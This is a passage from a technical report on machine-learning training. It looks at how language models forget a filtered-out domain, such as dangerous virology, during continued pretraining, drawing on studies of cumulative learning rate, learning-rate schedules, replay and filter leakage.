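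In a test on larger models, researchers inserted four benchmarks into the training of partly trained OLMo models, showing each question four times. The 7-billion-parameter model's scores rose by 17 percentage points on average, but it lost 87% of that gain after 25,000 more steps of normal training. The 1-billion-parameter model lost 96% of its gain within about 3,500 steps. The two forgetting curves lined up when the researchers allowed the larger model 5.9 times as many tokens, which is also the ratio of the models' sizes. If that rule holds more widely, developers need proportionally longer runs for larger models.

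### A better clock than steps

Steps at a high learning rate move the weights further, so the cumulative learning rate is a better way to compare schedules than the number of steps or tokens. The best evidence for this comes from *Octen-WebGR* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which trained a 4-billion-parameter language model to answer a search query with a short code for one web page. The model had to learn codes for 201 million pages from about 1.1 billion query-page pairs, many of which it saw only a few times.

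For each pair, the researchers added up the learning rates of all the steps since the model had last seen it. The model still ranked the right page among its top ten answers when this sum was below about 0.29. Pairs were half forgotten at 0.42 and forgotten above about 0.56. At the run's peak rate of 1e-4, reaching those sums takes 2,900, 4,200 and 5,600 steps.

The number of steps alone did not correctly predict forgetting. Some pairs appeared early in the final decay of a training round, with about 5,900 steps left. At the peak learning rate, those steps would have given a cumulative learning rate of 0.59, enough for the model to forget the pairs. Because the rate was falling, the total was only about 0.30, and the model ranked the right page first for 88.2% of these pairs, as often as for pairs it saw later.

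The weight decay in these runs was zero, so all of this forgetting came from overwriting. At a weight decay of 0.1, decay would halve an old weight after a cumulative learning rate of 6.9. Overwriting had half erased these pairs by 0.42, about a sixteenth of that.

The model wasn't running out of space either. Xu and colleagues found that quadrupling the number of pages from 8 million to 32 million didn't reduce what the model retained when they compared pairs followed by equal amounts of training. They estimate that the model stored 0.66 bits per parameter, well below published estimates of capacity. Evidently, a model can overwrite what it has learned before it is full, though limited capacity may add to the overwriting in models with very long training.

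The researchers varied the batch size to test whether the number of training examples affected forgetting. With batches of half to four times the normal size, and the learning rate scaled to match, the model retained about the same share of what it had learned at a given cumulative learning rate. They expected this if forgetting depends on how far the weights move, because an AdamW step is roughly the same size whatever the batch size. So at a fixed learning rate, halving the batch gives twice as many steps from the same text and should make the model forget more per token. The risk of instability limits how far a developer can shrink the batch.

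The thresholds don't transfer to other tasks, and even within this study they depend on the measure. When the test was whether the right page ranked first, larger models in a related experiment lost half the gain from a pair after a cumulative learning rate of only 0.04 to 0.12. By log-probability on the first half of each code, pairs followed by a cumulative learning rate of 0.2 kept only 20 to 29% less than pairs followed by 0.04. Models also forget a query paired with an arbitrary code more easily than a fact that fits with other things they have learned.

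Measuring how much the weights move would be a more direct way to time forgetting. *FOREVER* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds up the length of every update during fine-tuning and uses the total to decide when to replay old examples. This preserved earlier tasks better than replay at fixed intervals of steps, but the method also adjusts how strongly replay holds the weights in place, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of timing replay by weight movement. A developer could log the same total with little extra computation and use it to compare runs with different optimizers, which may move the weights by very different amounts at the same learning rate.

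### One document at a time

The most careful measurement on ordinary text is in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026). They repeated the midtraining of OLMo 2 1B, a stage of 50 billion tokens in which the learning rate falls linearly to zero. They prepared thousands of pairs of documents, matched by source, length and difficulty, and inserted one randomly chosen document from each pair into the training text. The official run had used the same text in the same order without the inserted documents, so it served as a control.

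For 4,832 of the pairs, the model saw the inserted document exactly once and had probably never seen either document before. The researchers tracked how much more the new run had gained on the inserted document than on its partner. Of the highest gain they measured after insertion, 68% was left after 1,000 to 2,000 updates, 39% after 4,000 to 6,000, and 19% after 12,000 to 16,000 (about 25 to 34 billion tokens). Checkpoints were 1,000 updates apart, so the researchers missed the true peak, and the percentages of that peak left must be lower.

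If every update erased the same share of what remained, a drop to 68% after about 1,500 updates would leave only 3% after 14,000. In fact, 19% remained, so forgetting slowed considerably. The falling learning rate explains at least part of the slowdown.

Because of the schedule, measuring only the final model would also have missed the forgetting. Documents inserted in the first 4,000 updates raised the log-likelihood by up to 0.084 nats per token, and 21% of that gain survived to the end. Documents inserted after update 20,000 raised it by only 0.022 nats, because the learning rate was already low, but 82% of that gain survived. Both groups therefore ended with a gain of about 0.018 nats. A high learning rate makes the model learn more from a document and forget more of what it read before.

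The effect mostly survived instruction tuning. It fell to 70% of its value at the end of midtraining after supervised fine-tuning, then recovered to 90% after training on people's preferences between answers, even though the model had not trained on the documents again. It was still at 89% after reinforcement learning. Part of the first drop was evidently temporary, much like the collapses in the experiments with invented biographies.

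### When the model saw the text

Two other studies with models of similar size tested how long the traces last over a whole pretraining run. In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) inserted single batches at nine points of a 100,000-step run and compared the model's loss on them with that of a model not trained on them. The loss kept falling for about 25 steps after the model had trained on a batch, perhaps because AdamW's running average of gradients kept moving the weights in the same direction. It then rose gradually until it matched the other model's loss, so the effect of a single pass over a text can fade until it is no longer measurable.

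In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained six 1-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens. They inserted book passages, biographies and test questions into the training data, some of them 256 times, during a different part of each run. When the insertions stopped after the first quarter, the final model had not memorized the texts. When they all came in the last quarter, it had memorized more than a model that saw them spread over the whole run.

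The first-quarter result probably overstates how easily a released model would forget. Bordt and colleagues cite evidence that models forget text faster if they are trained on it before they have learned good internal representations. A model is still learning these representations in the first quarter of pretraining.

*Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs* (Bergsma, Dey and Hestness, 2025) builds on such observations to forecast which training data a model will retain best. A training re-evaluation curve plots the final model's loss on every batch it trained on, in the original order. The curve dips where the model retained the text best. In one run, the learning rate fell to a hundredth of its peak after 70% of the steps, and the dip came just before that fall.

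To predict the curve, they start with the share of the final weights that comes from the update at step $i$:

$$c_i=\eta_i\lambda\prod_{j=i+1}^{T}(1-\eta_j\lambda)$$

The first part reflects how much the model could learn at that step, and the product is the weight-decay factor for everything afterwards. These shares alone make the model's memory for early batches look too good. The researchers correct this with the batch's position $\hat t$, which runs from 0 at the start of training to 1 at the end:

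$$\text{predicted loss}=1-\sqrt{c(\hat t)}\;\hat t^{\,m}$$

The formula predicts the shape of the curve but not its height, because both the shares and the loss are scaled. The exponent $m$ was fitted on models with 111 million parameters, and the predictions for models of up to 3.3 billion parameters still correlated at about 98% with the real curves.

Suppose a run has a constant learning rate, $m$ is 2, and weight decay leaves 34% of an update made halfway through. The square root of that share gives a dip 58% as large as the last batch's. The position term multiplies this by a quarter, so the predicted dip is about 15% as large. The researchers attribute the difference to drift in the whole model. An old update suited the weights at the time, and it becomes less useful as the other weights change.

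Overwriting during continued pretraining may depend on how long the new run is compared with the old one. When the researchers continued training a 3.9-billion-parameter model, they had to count its position from the beginning of pretraining to predict the curve correctly. The model had already trained on 900 billion tokens, and the continued run added 18 billion, so a batch from the end of pretraining ends up at position 0.98, where the correction is slight for any moderate $m$. If the continued run were as long as pretraining, the same batch would end up at position 0.5. A heavily trained model may therefore be hard to make forget quickly. However, the formula describes how well a model retains single batches, and nobody has tested it on a domain that stops appearing.

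### From single passages to a whole domain

All these studies track particular texts that a model saw a few times or within one window, and they measure forgetting from soon after that exposure, when it is fastest. A released model is past that stage for most of its training text. It was trained on its first virology papers hundreds of billions of tokens ago, and whatever it retains from them has already survived much overwriting. Only the most recent papers would still be fading quickly, and the model was trained on those at a low learning rate, so they had little effect on it to begin with.

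Models also remember material better when it is repeated over a long period. In the contamination experiments of Bordt and colleagues, models retained questions best when the repetitions were spread evenly over the run. When questions appeared 144 times in one window, the model had no advantage on them after 12.5 billion further tokens. Bordt and Pawelczyk spread 144 repetitions over their whole run, and the final model still scored 19 points higher on those questions. Recency accounts for part of the difference because some of the repetitions came near the end, but a domain in ordinary web text also appears near the end of training. This agrees with the earlier finding that later training erodes a subject less if it was part of the pretraining mix.

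A domain also leaves a larger trace than one document. Banaei and colleagues found that the effect of a paper grew almost exactly in proportion to the number of copies, from 0.023 nats per token for one copy to 0.73 for 32. If a trace halved after every fixed amount of cumulative learning rate, a trace 32 times as large would need five more halvings to reach the same level. Common facts about viruses appear in far more than 32 documents, so they would probably need even more.

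Related text also contributes to what the model knows about a domain. The inserted documents in that study were mostly scientific papers from arXiv, and papers the model had never seen gained 0.042 nats per token because it had trained on similar ones, nearly twice what a paper gained from its own inclusion. The forgetting curves exclude this shared gain because they compare two documents from the same source. A filter would remove the other virology papers too, but the remaining texts on biology and medicine would still contribute some of what they provided.

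Some knowledge can't fade at all, because the model keeps relearning it from the remaining text. Bordt and Pawelczyk took 1,000 passages that the original OLMo 2 1B could complete word for word and removed every exact copy from the training text. A model trained without them still completed 74.4% of the passages correctly. Many were software licenses and other boilerplate that exists in numerous near-copies, so the figure would be much lower for specialist facts. Still, the result shows that filtering out one wording achieves little if others remain.

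Most of these experiments measure memory for exact wording, but the main facts of a domain usually appear in training data in many different wordings. Wei and colleagues found that, with many repetitions, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on paraphrased biographies was better at giving a person's details from the name alone than one trained on identical copies. Knowledge learned this way is less tied to one passage. It is probably also harder to overwrite, although the experiment didn't test this.

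Forgetting may be faster when a filter removes a whole domain than it was in these studies, where the training text still included documents of the same general kind, such as other scientific papers. Removing all of them could cause the drift described earlier for domains that compete for the same weights. These experiments would not have detected that drift, but it should be small for a rare subject like dangerous virology.

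The measured rates are probably an upper limit on how fast a model can lose a domain it has known since the start of pretraining. Of the models tested, the 7-billion-parameter OLMo is closest in size to those of Tice and colleagues. If its batches were as large as those of the 1-billion-parameter OLMo, about 4 million tokens, it needed about 100 billion tokens to lose 87% of a recent and shallow memory. That is nearly a fifth of the 550 billion tokens on which Tice and colleagues trained each model from scratch. A higher learning rate could shorten the run, but knowledge of the domain is older and better supported than the memory in that test. A developer should therefore expect to need at least 100 billion tokens of retained text.

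## Decay, constant rates and repeated rewarming

If forgetting depends mainly on the cumulative learning rate, the fastest schedule would warm up to the peak and stay there. A cosine schedule from 3e-4 to 3e-5 averages 55% of its peak, so a run that never decayed would reach the same total in just over half the steps. But skipping the decay would also leave the model worse at everything, so the developer has to decide when to lower the rate and whether to raise it again afterwards.

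### Why the rate has to come down

Ibrahim and colleagues warmed their small model up to a learning rate of 3e-4 and held it there for all of SlimPajama or the German corpus. On both datasets, runs that decayed the rate after rewarming reached a clearly lower loss on the new text. On SlimPajama, rewarming without a later decay did even worse than keeping the rate at 3e-5 throughout.

The decay can be short. *Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026) describes a 630-million-parameter model trained on 200 billion tokens of web text and then on another 21 billion tokens, which included 2 to 10 billion tokens of mathematics. The researchers varied when the learning rate began to fall, both for this model and for a larger one of a different design. In all 19 sweeps, the loss on the new material was lowest when the decay took up the last 10 to 40% of the training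 that followed the material's first appearance. Starting the decay at that first appearance gave a higher loss, as did never decaying. The learning rate was still at its peak when the new material arrived, so these experiments did not test rewarming.

Decay also lowers the loss on old text. In Ibrahim and colleagues' SlimPajama run with a peak learning rate of 3e-4, nearly a quarter of the rise in Pile loss had reversed by the end, although the model never trained on the Pile again.

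Part of this happened because the jitter from a high learning rate died down. Another likely reason is that both corpora draw on Common Crawl, GitHub, arXiv, Wikipedia, Stack Exchange and books, so SlimPajama partly served as replay. The model may also have improved at English in general, which would lower the loss on any English text.

A well-filtered corpus has no such overlap with the removed domain, but it contains the neighboring subjects, so loss on virology would probably still fall somewhat during decay.

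### Schedules that avoid rewarming

Ibrahim and colleagues also proposed a way to avoid repeated rewarming, which they call an infinite learning rate schedule. It has four phases:

$$
\eta_t=\begin{cases}
\eta_{max}\,\dfrac{t}{T_w} & \text{warmup}\\[6pt]
f(t) & \text{cooldown}\\[4pt]
\eta_{const} & \text{constant}\\[4pt]
\eta_{const}\left(\dfrac{\eta_{min}}{\eta_{const}}\right)^{\frac{t-t_a}{t_e-t_a}} & \text{annealing}
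\end{cases}
$$

The function $f$ lowers the rate from the peak to $\eta_{const}$ along a cosine or inverse square root curve. Annealing runs from step $t_a$ to step $t_e$ and shrinks the rate by the same factor at every step. If the rate falls from 1e-4 to 1e-5, it is 3.2e-5 halfway through.

Warmup and cooldown happen only once. The developer releases the annealed model but keeps the checkpoint from just before annealing, and the next round of training starts from that checkpoint at $\eta_{const}$. In the first test, on three successive 100-billion-token parts of SlimPajama, this worked about as well as repeated cosine cycles, with negligible forgetting when training moved from one part to the next, though all three parts had the same mix of text.

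Singh, Janson and colleagues (2026) tested the schedule on changing data in *Beyond Cosine Decay*, first released in 2025. They trained language models on web text, then code, then German, with 100 billion tokens of each. After the code stage, without replay, the average score on seven mostly English benchmarks was 38.6 with repeated cosine cycles, 40.1 with a constant rate of 1e-4 and 39.3 with a constant rate of 2e-4. Every infinite schedule also gave a lower loss on the original web text than the cosine cycles did. The 1e-4 model learned code slightly less well than the cosine model, while the 2e-4 model roughly matched it.

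The same researchers trained image models on ImageNet, then on pictures of places, then on a small collection about fire risk. Accuracy on ImageNet started at about 60% and ended at 33.4% with cosine cycles and 36.4% with the infinite schedule.

Part of this benefit probably comes from taking smaller steps rather than from avoiding rewarming. The constant rate is below the original peak, whereas a repeated cosine cycle climbs back up each time, and the lower of the two constant rates preserved more of the web text.

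A developer who wants forgetting can reverse most of the infinite schedule. That schedule starts from a checkpoint saved before the learning rate decayed, skips the warmup and holds a moderate rate. The reversed schedule would start from the checkpoint saved after full decay, warm up to the original peak and hold the rate there. It should keep the final annealing, because the abilities the developer wants to keep depend on it.

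### Many short cycles

Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025) ran the longest series of rewarmings, in *TiC-LM*. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 110 billion tokens of web text from May 2013, then updated it 113 times, each time on a later crawl of the web. In the larger experiments, each update used about 3 billion tokens. The table shows three schedules without replay. Excess loss is the updated model's loss minus the loss of a model trained on all the crawls together.

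| Schedule | Excess loss on the current crawl | Excess loss on earlier crawls | Average of 22 benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine cycles, same peak every time | −0.011 | 0.082 | 49.6 |
| Cosine cycles, shrinking peaks | −0.002 | 0.058 | 48.8 |
| Inverse square root with short cooldowns | −0.007 | 0.067 | 49.4 |

Cycles that always returned to the same peak learning rate caused the most forgetting and gave the best fit to the current crawl. They did not lower the benchmark average, which is encouraging when forgetting is the goal. However, the benchmarks test abilities that every new crawl exercises. On Wikipedia passages whose facts had not changed, excess loss on earlier versions was 0.026 with the fixed peak and 0.010 with shrinking peaks, so the extra forgetting also affected knowledge a developer would want to keep.

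The results on documentation for NumPy, a Python library for numerical work, resemble the loss of a domain. This documentation is most prominent in the older crawls. The fixed-peak models got better at it until about 2016 and then gradually forgot it until 2024. That decline took more than 200 billion tokens, which fits the slow pace expected for a removed domain, though NumPy never disappeared from the web.

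Short cycles also limit how high the learning rate can go. The best peak for each update was 1e-4, one-thirtieth of the original training peak, and higher peaks worsened every measure, including the loss on the current crawl. Li and colleagues suspect their result differs from the advice to return to the original peak because their rounds are smaller and more frequent. With 3 billion tokens per round, the model has little time to recover.

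All three schedules rewarm for every crawl and differ mainly in how high the later peaks are. The experiment is therefore evidence that higher rates cause more forgetting, but it can't show whether several cycles cause more forgetting than one long run at the same peak.

### A law for the loss after the text changes

Wang and colleagues provide a formula that can compare such schedules. They fitted it to the loss curves of continued runs with constant, cosine and warmup-stable-decay schedules, and it also predicted the curves of schedules they had left out of the fit. In slightly simplified notation, the loss during continued pretraining is

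$$
L=\underbrace{L_0+A\,(S_{old}+S_{new})^{-\alpha}-C_1D_{old}-C_2D_{new}}_{\text{if the text had not changed}}+\underbrace{B\left(1-(1+E\,S_{new})^{-\beta}\right)}_{\text{effect of the change}}
$$

$S_{old}$ and $S_{new}$ are the cumulative learning rates of the original and the continued run. The other capital letters and the exponents are fitted constants, except for $D$, which measures how far the rate has fallen within each run:

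$$D=\sum_{i=1}^{t}\sum_{k=1}^{i}(\eta_{k-1}-\eta_k)\,0.999^{\,i-k}$$

Each drop in the learning rate increases $D$ by an amount that grows over a few thousand steps to about 1,000 times the drop. Each rise decreases $D$ in the same way. For a model trained on web text and then on a knowledge-heavy corpus, the fitted $C_2$ was about 0.26. Rewarming from 2e-5 to 2e-4 would therefore eventually raise the loss by $0.26\times1000\times0.00018$, or about 0.05 nats. Returning the rate to 2e-5 would eventually lower the loss by the same amount.

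The first part of the formula is what we would measure in an unfiltered control run. The second part corresponds to the difference between the filtered run and the control, and it contains no $D$. So according to the law, the damage from rewarming disappears with decay, while the effect of the new text depends only on the cumulative learning rate, not on the order of high and low rates or the number of cycles.

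The law also explains how loss on old text can rise and later fall below where it began. The first part keeps shrinking as training continues, and if the text changes only slightly, this can outweigh the second part. Filtering out a rare subject changes the text very little, so loss on virology could end below its starting value even though the model would know less virology than the control.

The effect of the change was nearly the same for models of 106 million to 1.7 billion parameters, and for models that had trained for different lengths of time before the switch. This seems to conflict with the evidence that small, long-trained models forget most, but the runs that found a similar effect held the rate constant, so they didn't include the sharpening that decay causes. None of the models were large or trained for very long by current standards.

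### Three schedules at equal tokens

Suppose a model's original training peaked at 2e-4 and ended at 2e-5. The developer continues it for 10,000 steps of 4 million tokens, or 40 billion tokens in all, and considers three schedules:

- **Plateau:** warm up to 2e-4 over 1% of the run, hold that rate, and decay linearly to 2e-5 over the last 20%.
- **Cycles:** warm up to 2e-4 and decay linearly to 2e-5, five times in a row.
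- **Constant low rate:** stay at 2e-5.

As $S_{new}$ grows, the effect of the change approaches $B$, the full distance between a model that keeps training on the old text and one trained only on the new text. The share of that distance covered is $1-(1+E\,S_{new})^{-\beta}$. Wang and colleagues fit $E=99.35$ for web text but don't print a value for $\beta$, so this example assumes 0.5. For the plateau, $S_{new}$ is 1.81, which gives a share of $1-1/\sqrt{180.8}$, or 93%. The table also shows each schedule compressed into a run a tenth as long.

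| Schedule | Cumulative learning rate over 40 billion tokens | Distance covered after 4 billion tokens | Distance covered after 40 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plateau | 1.81 | 77% | 93% |
| Five cycles | 1.10 | 71% | 90% |
| Constant low rate | 0.20 | 42% | 78% |

With $\beta=0.3$, the figures after 4 billion tokens would be 59%, 52% and 28%. The ranking is the same for any positive $\beta$, because it depends only on the cumulative learning rate. A single linear decay over the whole run would have the same total as the five cycles, so the law predicts no benefit from cycling.

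The percentages are far too optimistic for a removed domain because they describe a switch between whole corpora, in which the model quickly adjusts to a new style and mix of subjects. If a domain faded ten times more slowly, $E$ would be a tenth as large, and the figures for 4 billion tokens would apply to 40 billion. Slow forgetting also makes the choice of schedule matter more. While the share forgotten is still small, it grows in proportion to the cumulative learning rate, so the plateau would remove about 1.6 times as much as the cycles and nine times as much as the constant low rate.

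The theory in *Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* points to a larger advantage for the plateau. In its simplified model, noise from each batch disturbs every feature, including those that the current text doesn't train. In the notation used earlier for jitter, such a feature takes the step $w\leftarrow w-\eta\,\xi$, and nothing pulls it back. The disturbances add up, and the expected loss from that feature rises by

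$$\tfrac12\,h\,s^2\sum_t\eta_t^2$$

Decay can't reverse this, because it only reduces fluctuations in weights that the training text keeps pulling towards a minimum. The plateau's sum of squared learning rates is about 2.3 times that of the cycles and 87 times that of the constant low rate. The grammar experiments of Luo and colleagues are consistent with this, since the square of the learning rate also determined the speed of erasure there.

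If this happened in a filtered run, it would be the selective damage a developer wants. But the simplified model assumes that noise reaches features the retained text never activates. In the linear models discussed earlier, such features receive no gradient and therefore no noise. The effect is more plausible for features that are occasionally active on retained text but not needed to predict it.

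The evidence for the three schedules is uneven. There is good evidence that a long plateau with a short decay helps a model learn new text, but the claim that it also removes a filtered domain fastest is inferred from the law and from work on cumulative learning rate. Ibrahim and colleagues' experiments directly support staying at a low rate as the gentlest option, because it caused the least forgetting. The case for cycles is mostly conjecture. Each rewarming might damage the model's knowledge of virology while each decay repairs only the retained subjects, so that the losses accumulate. No experiment has separated this effect from that of the peak height, and Gupta and colleagues suggest that a rewarmed model returns to its old minimum, which counts against the idea.

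The plateau also lets the developer decide when to stop during the run, whereas a cosine schedule requires fixing its length at the start. This is useful because nobody can say in advance how many tokens a model will need to forget a domain. The developer can save a checkpoint every 25 billion tokens or so, anneal a copy of it over a few billion more, and run the relearning test on the copy. If the copy still relearns virology too quickly, the developer can continue training from the checkpoint saved before annealing, without another rewarming.

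## Replay and texts the filter misses

Even a good schedule achieves little if the removed domain keeps appearing in the training text. Every filter misses some documents, and each virology paper it misses trains the model on virology again. Nobody seems to have measured how much this slows forgetting during continued training on filtered text. Replay experiments come close to measuring it, because an old text affects the model the same way whether the developer included it deliberately or by mistake.

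### How much a little old text preserves

Ibrahim and colleagues repeated their German and SlimPajama runs with various shares of the Pile mixed in. Old tokens again replaced new ones (compute-equivalent replay), so at 1% replay the German run contained 2 billion tokens of the Pile and 198 billion of German. Within each run, the old text made up the same share of every batch and appeared in its original training order. All the runs rewarmed the learning rate to 3e-4 and decayed it to 3e-5.

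The losses in the table come from the paper, while the gap closed was calculated for this report. As before, the gap runs from the starting loss of 2.17 to the losses of models trained only on German (3.97) or only on SlimPajama (2.51).

| Replay | Pile loss after German | Gap closed | Pile loss after SlimPajama | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.56 | 77% | 2.44 | 79% |
| 1% | 2.83 | 37% | 2.26 | 26% |
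| 5% | 2.57 | 22% | 2.23 | 18% |
| 10% | 2.46 | 16% | 2.21 | 12% |
| 25% | 2.33 | 9% | no run | |
| 50% | 2.24 | 4% | 2.16 | −3% |

A 1% share of replay prevented more than half of the forgetting. In the German run this was 2 billion tokens, less than a hundredth of the model's original training data. Each additional percentage point helped less. Raising the share from 1% to 5% lowered the Pile loss by 0.26, and another fivefold increase, to 25%, lowered it by 0.24. If the same pattern held for smaller shares, 0.04% replay would lower the loss from 3.56 to about 3.3, but the smallest share in the German runs was 1%.

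Model size made little difference. With 5% replay, the share of the gap closed after training on SlimPajama fell from 70% to 12% for the 10-billion-parameter model and from 79% to 18% for the small one.

Replay also barely changed the loss on the new German text, which was 1.11 without replay and 1.12 with 1% replay. A developer who watches only the training loss would therefore not notice a leak of this size.

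A whole corpus is an imperfect stand-in for one domain, which could need either more or less leaked text to survive than the German runs suggest. Most of what the model lost in those runs was English itself, and any random sample of English provides practice in its grammar and common words. But one virology paper does little to preserve a fact that appears only in another, so a small leak may preserve the vocabulary and style of virology while the model forgets many individual facts. The domain would need less leaked text if related material helped preserve it. German text does almost nothing to maintain English, whereas a filtered web corpus still contains plenty of biology that supports the removed subject.

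### A law for small amounts of replay

Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, measured the effect of smaller shares. They trained models of 41 million to 1.27 billion parameters on general web text, then fine-tuned them on one of twelve specialist collections. They varied the amount of specialist text from 300,000 to 30 million tokens and the share of replay from 0 to 5%. Over 1,500 runs, this formula predicted the loss on general text after fine-tuning with an average error of about 0.5%:

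$$L_{\text{after}}=L_{\text{before}}+A\,\frac{D^{\beta}}{\left((1+Bp)\,N\right)^{\alpha}}+E$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ the number of distinct fine-tuning tokens and $p$ the share of replay. The other letters are constants fitted separately for each collection. More new text increases forgetting, and a larger model reduces it. Replay reduces forgetting as much as multiplying $N$ by $1+Bp$ would. Bethune and colleagues interpret this as a fraction $p$ of the parameters remaining devoted to the old text, where they are $B$ times as efficient because the model's features already suit that text.

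The last column of the table, calculated from the constants, shows how many times smaller the middle term becomes with 1% replay.

| New text | $\alpha$ | $\beta$ | $A$ | $B$ | $E$ | Reduction at 1% replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 0.53 | 0.10 | 239 | 287 | 0.05 | 2-fold |
| arXiv papers | 0.74 | 0.30 | 1,523 | 544 | 0.06 | 4-fold |
| Mathematics exercises | 0.74 | 0.44 | 389 | 9,135 | 0.06 | 28-fold |

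For arXiv, the calculation is $(1+544\times0.01)^{0.74}=6.44^{0.74}\approx4$. According to the formula, fine-tuning the smallest model on 30 million tokens of arXiv papers raises its general loss by 0.68 nats without replay and by 0.22 nats with 1% replay. For the mathematics exercises, which resemble web text least, 1% replay reduces the increase from 1.82 nats to 0.12.

The constant $E$ remains even if all the text is replay. The researchers fine-tuned at a constant learning rate, a thirtieth of the original peak. This was higher than the final pretraining rate, so it undid some of the benefit of the earlier decay. Rewarming causes the same temporary damage even when the text doesn't change, so the middle term is the better measure of forgetting.

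The absolute amounts of old text were very small. In one run with 1% replay, the model had trained on only about 600,000 replayed tokens when it performed best on the new subject. The researchers also tried repeating a small set of old text. A few tens of thousands of tokens could be enough if the fine-tuning was short, but in longer runs the model memorized the repeated passages and its loss on other general text rose. So ten different virology papers that a filter misses would probably preserve more virology knowledge than ten copies of one paper would.

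These runs lasted at most 12,000 steps at a low learning rate, and they replayed general text while training on mostly narrow text. In a filtered run, the leaked text is narrow and everything else is general, so the proportions are reversed and the formula's constants don't carry over.

### Why such a small share is enough

A simple model shows how 1% of the text can hold its own against the other 99%. Suppose that training can move the weights along one direction. The removed domain is best served at position 0, where its loss is $\tfrac12bw^2$, and the retained text at position 1, where its loss is $\tfrac12a(w-1)^2$. If the domain makes up a share $p$ of the training text, the two pulls balance at

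$$w=\frac{1}{1+\dfrac{b}{a}\cdot\dfrac{p}{1-p}}\approx\frac{1}{1+Bp},\qquad B=\frac{b}{a}$$

The ratio $B$ measures how much more this direction matters to the domain than to the retained text. With $B=100$ and no leak, the weights end at position 1. A 1% leak holds them at about 0.5. Because the loss depends on the square of the distance, the loss on the domain then rises only about a quarter as much as it would have without the leak.

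Bethune and colleagues found the same expression, $1+Bp$, by fitting, although their exponent is lower than the 2 in this model. The model also suggests that leaked text best protects the knowledge that was already slowest to be forgotten. If a feature matters only to virology, $a$ is close to zero and $B$ is very large. Only weight decay and stray noise act against such a feature, and with enough steps even occasional virology papers can repair the damage.

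### A filter that misses one text in five

Suppose the removed domain makes up 5% of a corpus and the filter misses a fifth of it. The filter then removes 4 of every 100 tokens and leaves 96, one of which belongs to the domain. The domain still makes up 1.04% of the training text, or about a billion tokens in a run of 100 billion.

In the replay experiments, including 1% Pile text in the training data reduced the gap closed from 77% to 37% after German and from 79% to 26% after SlimPajama. If a single domain behaved the same way and a filter caught 80% of its text, the remaining 20% would prevent half to two thirds of the forgetting. The loss could be larger, because the filter reduces the domain's share of the training text only to a fifth of its former level, while 1% replay reduced the Pile's share to a hundredth.

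Because of the leak, the model also moves towards one trained from scratch on the leaky text, rather than towards the reference model that never trained on the domain. A longer run or a higher learning rate won't take it past that point.

Marosi and Antal provide a formula for how much such a model would know. They trained models from scratch while removing part of the training signal for one skill. Let $f$ be the share of the skill's examples that remain, and $\tau$ the support that the skill gets from the rest of the text. When models are compared at the same loss on everything else,

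$$\frac{\text{odds}(f)}{\text{odds}(1)}=\frac{f+\tau}{1+\tau}$$

The odds are the probability of a right answer divided by the probability of a wrong one. The formula predicted the results closely for chess models learning to escape check, and fairly well for a 7-billion-parameter language model learning countries' capitals. It was less accurate for several other skills unless the researchers fitted it to them.

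In the best-trained chess models, $\tau$ was about 0.015. The table applies that value to a hypothetical skill on which the fully trained model is right 90% of the time.

| Share of examples that remain | Probability of a right answer |
|---|---|
| 0% | 12% |
| 1% | 18% |
| 5% | 37% |
| 20% | 66% |
| 100% | 90% |

A filter that misses a fifth of the examples leaves most of the skill, and even one that misses a twentieth leaves three times as much of it as a perfect filter would. Earlier in the chess models' training, $\tau$ was about 0.15. At that value, the model would be right 54% of the time without any examples, so perfect filtering helps most when the rest of the text does little to support the skill.

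### Leaks in a model that already knows the subject

Those models learned from scratch, whereas a continued run starts with a model that has already mastered the domain. Marosi and Antal also tested this case, using chess models that could escape from check. They removed the skill in four ways, two by further training without the relevant examples (for 8 million or 64 million tokens) and two by unlearning methods. They then returned a tenth of the examples. The models reached a set level of skill in 51 of 52 cases, although 26 of these were already at that level when the examples returned. Models that had never learned the skill reached that level in only 5 of 13 cases.

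The further training without examples is close to filtered continued pretraining, except that the researchers kept the positions with a check in the text and only stopped training the models to predict the replies. The amount of forgetting varied greatly between skills. In small models of chemical notation, the probability of correctly closing a ring fell from about 0.9 to at most 0.04. After the same treatment, language models with 300 million parameters still scored 0.65 to 0.74 on subject–verb agreement, compared with about 0.50 for models never trained on it.

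The models probably kept much of the chemical skill they seemed to have forgotten. Once the examples returned, models that had never known the skill needed 4 to 11 times as many tokens to reach the target as models that had known it before. A model that never has to predict ring-closing symbols can appear to lose the skill because it quickly learns to make those symbols unlikely everywhere. A leak of a few percent would keep the symbols in use and prevent even this superficial loss.

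In another experiment, the researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model from scratch on text with only 3% of the usual amount of Rust, a programming language. After training on about 259,000 tokens of Rust, the model predicted Rust terms with 52% accuracy, compared with 76% for the unfiltered model. When the researchers restored the full mix, the model made up half of this difference within 9.4 million tokens of general text. Rust was 0.22% of the mix, so only about 21,000 of those tokens would have been Rust. For a large model, a leak can therefore matter even when it is far below 1% of the text.

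### What real filters leave behind

In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) trained a 64-million-parameter model on children's stories in English and Spanish. They filtered out the Spanish stories but deliberately let varying amounts through. The model's loss on Spanish dropped quickly when even a small share of the Spanish stories remained.

The classifier that O'Brien and colleagues built for hazardous biology caught 98% of the relevant documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were relevant. If a filter had the same rates for a domain that makes up 5% of a corpus, the text it missed would be about 0.11% of the remaining training text, or 110 million tokens in a run of 100 billion. The filter would also remove 11% of the corpus, more than half of it from outside the domain.

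The developer has to choose between these two kinds of error. Tice and colleagues set their keyword filter to catch as much as possible and accepted many false alarms, which they consider unsuitable for a production model. O'Brien and colleagues also tried passing flagged documents to a second classifier, which saved harmless documents from removal but let more relevant ones through.

For forgetting, missed texts are the worse error because they train the model on the subject it is supposed to lose. But false alarms also do harm in a continued run. If the filter wrongly removes most articles on vaccination, the model may forget vaccination along with virology.

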